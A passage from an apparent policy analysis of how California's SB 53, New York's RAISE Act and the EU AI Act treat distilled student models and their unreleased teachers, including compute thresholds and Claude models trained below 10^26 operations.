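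A student that starts from an existing model's parameters is easier to classify. Training it further looks like a material change to the earlier model, so the earlier model's computation counts. Most students of specialist teachers would start this way, so the rule probably works better for them than for a small model trained from scratch to imitate a much larger one.

When a student is trained from scratch on its teacher's text, the state receives a confidential summary about the unreleased teacher, but the law requires no report on the student, even though the student is the model the public can use. Many developers publish system cards anyway, but in this case they do so by choice.

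California's legislators foresaw part of the problem when they wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Outsiders have no reliable way to identify a teacher, so a rule about teachers would do badly on that criterion unless the state also made developers keep records of their teachers and let inspectors see those records.

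Recommendations in the Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not yet law but would go further. They would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Testing during training would cover a teacher before its student existed, or at least before the student's release.

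### New York

When Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, a model could count as a frontier model because of its teacher. The Act covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The example student would easily have qualified, because 6 × 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of dollars at ordinary prices.

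The clause defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent abilities. But specialist teachers are usually the same size as their students, and on-policy distillation works more like reinforcement learning than ordinary supervised learning. A developer could therefore have argued that the clause missed most of the distillation that companies described in 2026. The developer could also have argued that a much weaker student didn't have "similar or equivalent" abilities.

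New York has probably dropped the clause. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and complained that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as bringing the Act into line with California's law, which has no such clause. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two laws now have largely the same scope. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes only the start of the new definition of a frontier model, but that part also follows California's wording.

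An article in the National Law Review, by contrast, says that models made by knowledge distillation remain covered after the amendments. But the article predates their passage by the legislature, and it uses a $100 million cost threshold for frontier models that seems to come from the older text. The later accounts are more likely to be right.

The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department could perhaps use that power to ask about teachers, but bringing distilled models back under the Act would be harder if the legislature removed them on purpose. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so developers already have three state laws to follow.

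Here is how each rule applies to the example, assuming the student started from random parameters and the company earns enough revenue to have the full duties.

| Rule | Teacher, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, never released | Student, 6 × 10²⁵ operations, released |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no duties while it stays internal | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model; confidential risk summaries, no public report | Not a frontier model, unless running the teacher counts |
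| New York's RAISE Act as first signed | Frontier model | Frontier model because of its teacher |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Frontier model | Probably the same as in California |

Behemoth and Maverick would probably fall outside every American version. Behemoth's pretraining probably took about half the threshold number of operations. Even New York's original clause wouldn't have covered Maverick, because its teacher, Behemoth, was not a frontier model.

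### Claude models below the threshold

The American threshold may already be too high to cover many leading models. In December 2026 Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 reports the same statement from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who added that many took far fewer. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, those models aren't frontier models under its law, however capable they are. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold.

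It isn't clear what Anthropic's figure includes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that it covers post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Neither the original statement nor the clarification, as reported, mentions the cost of running a teacher or generating synthetic data, and nothing suggests that the figure includes the cost of training a teacher.

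The statement also covers only "most" of the models that Anthropic released, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could have used more, as a commenter named Vladimir_Nesov pointed out under the post. It doesn't cover the three internal models. The same commenter guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 might have learned partly by distillation from an early stage of Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

Kaplan credits the low figures to better algorithms, and that could well be the whole explanation. But distillation would also produce low figures, because a student model can appear to need little computation when the computation-heavy search for new abilities took place in its teacher. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know which models taught each Claude model and how much computation went into those teachers. No law now in force clearly requires Anthropic to publish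 that information.
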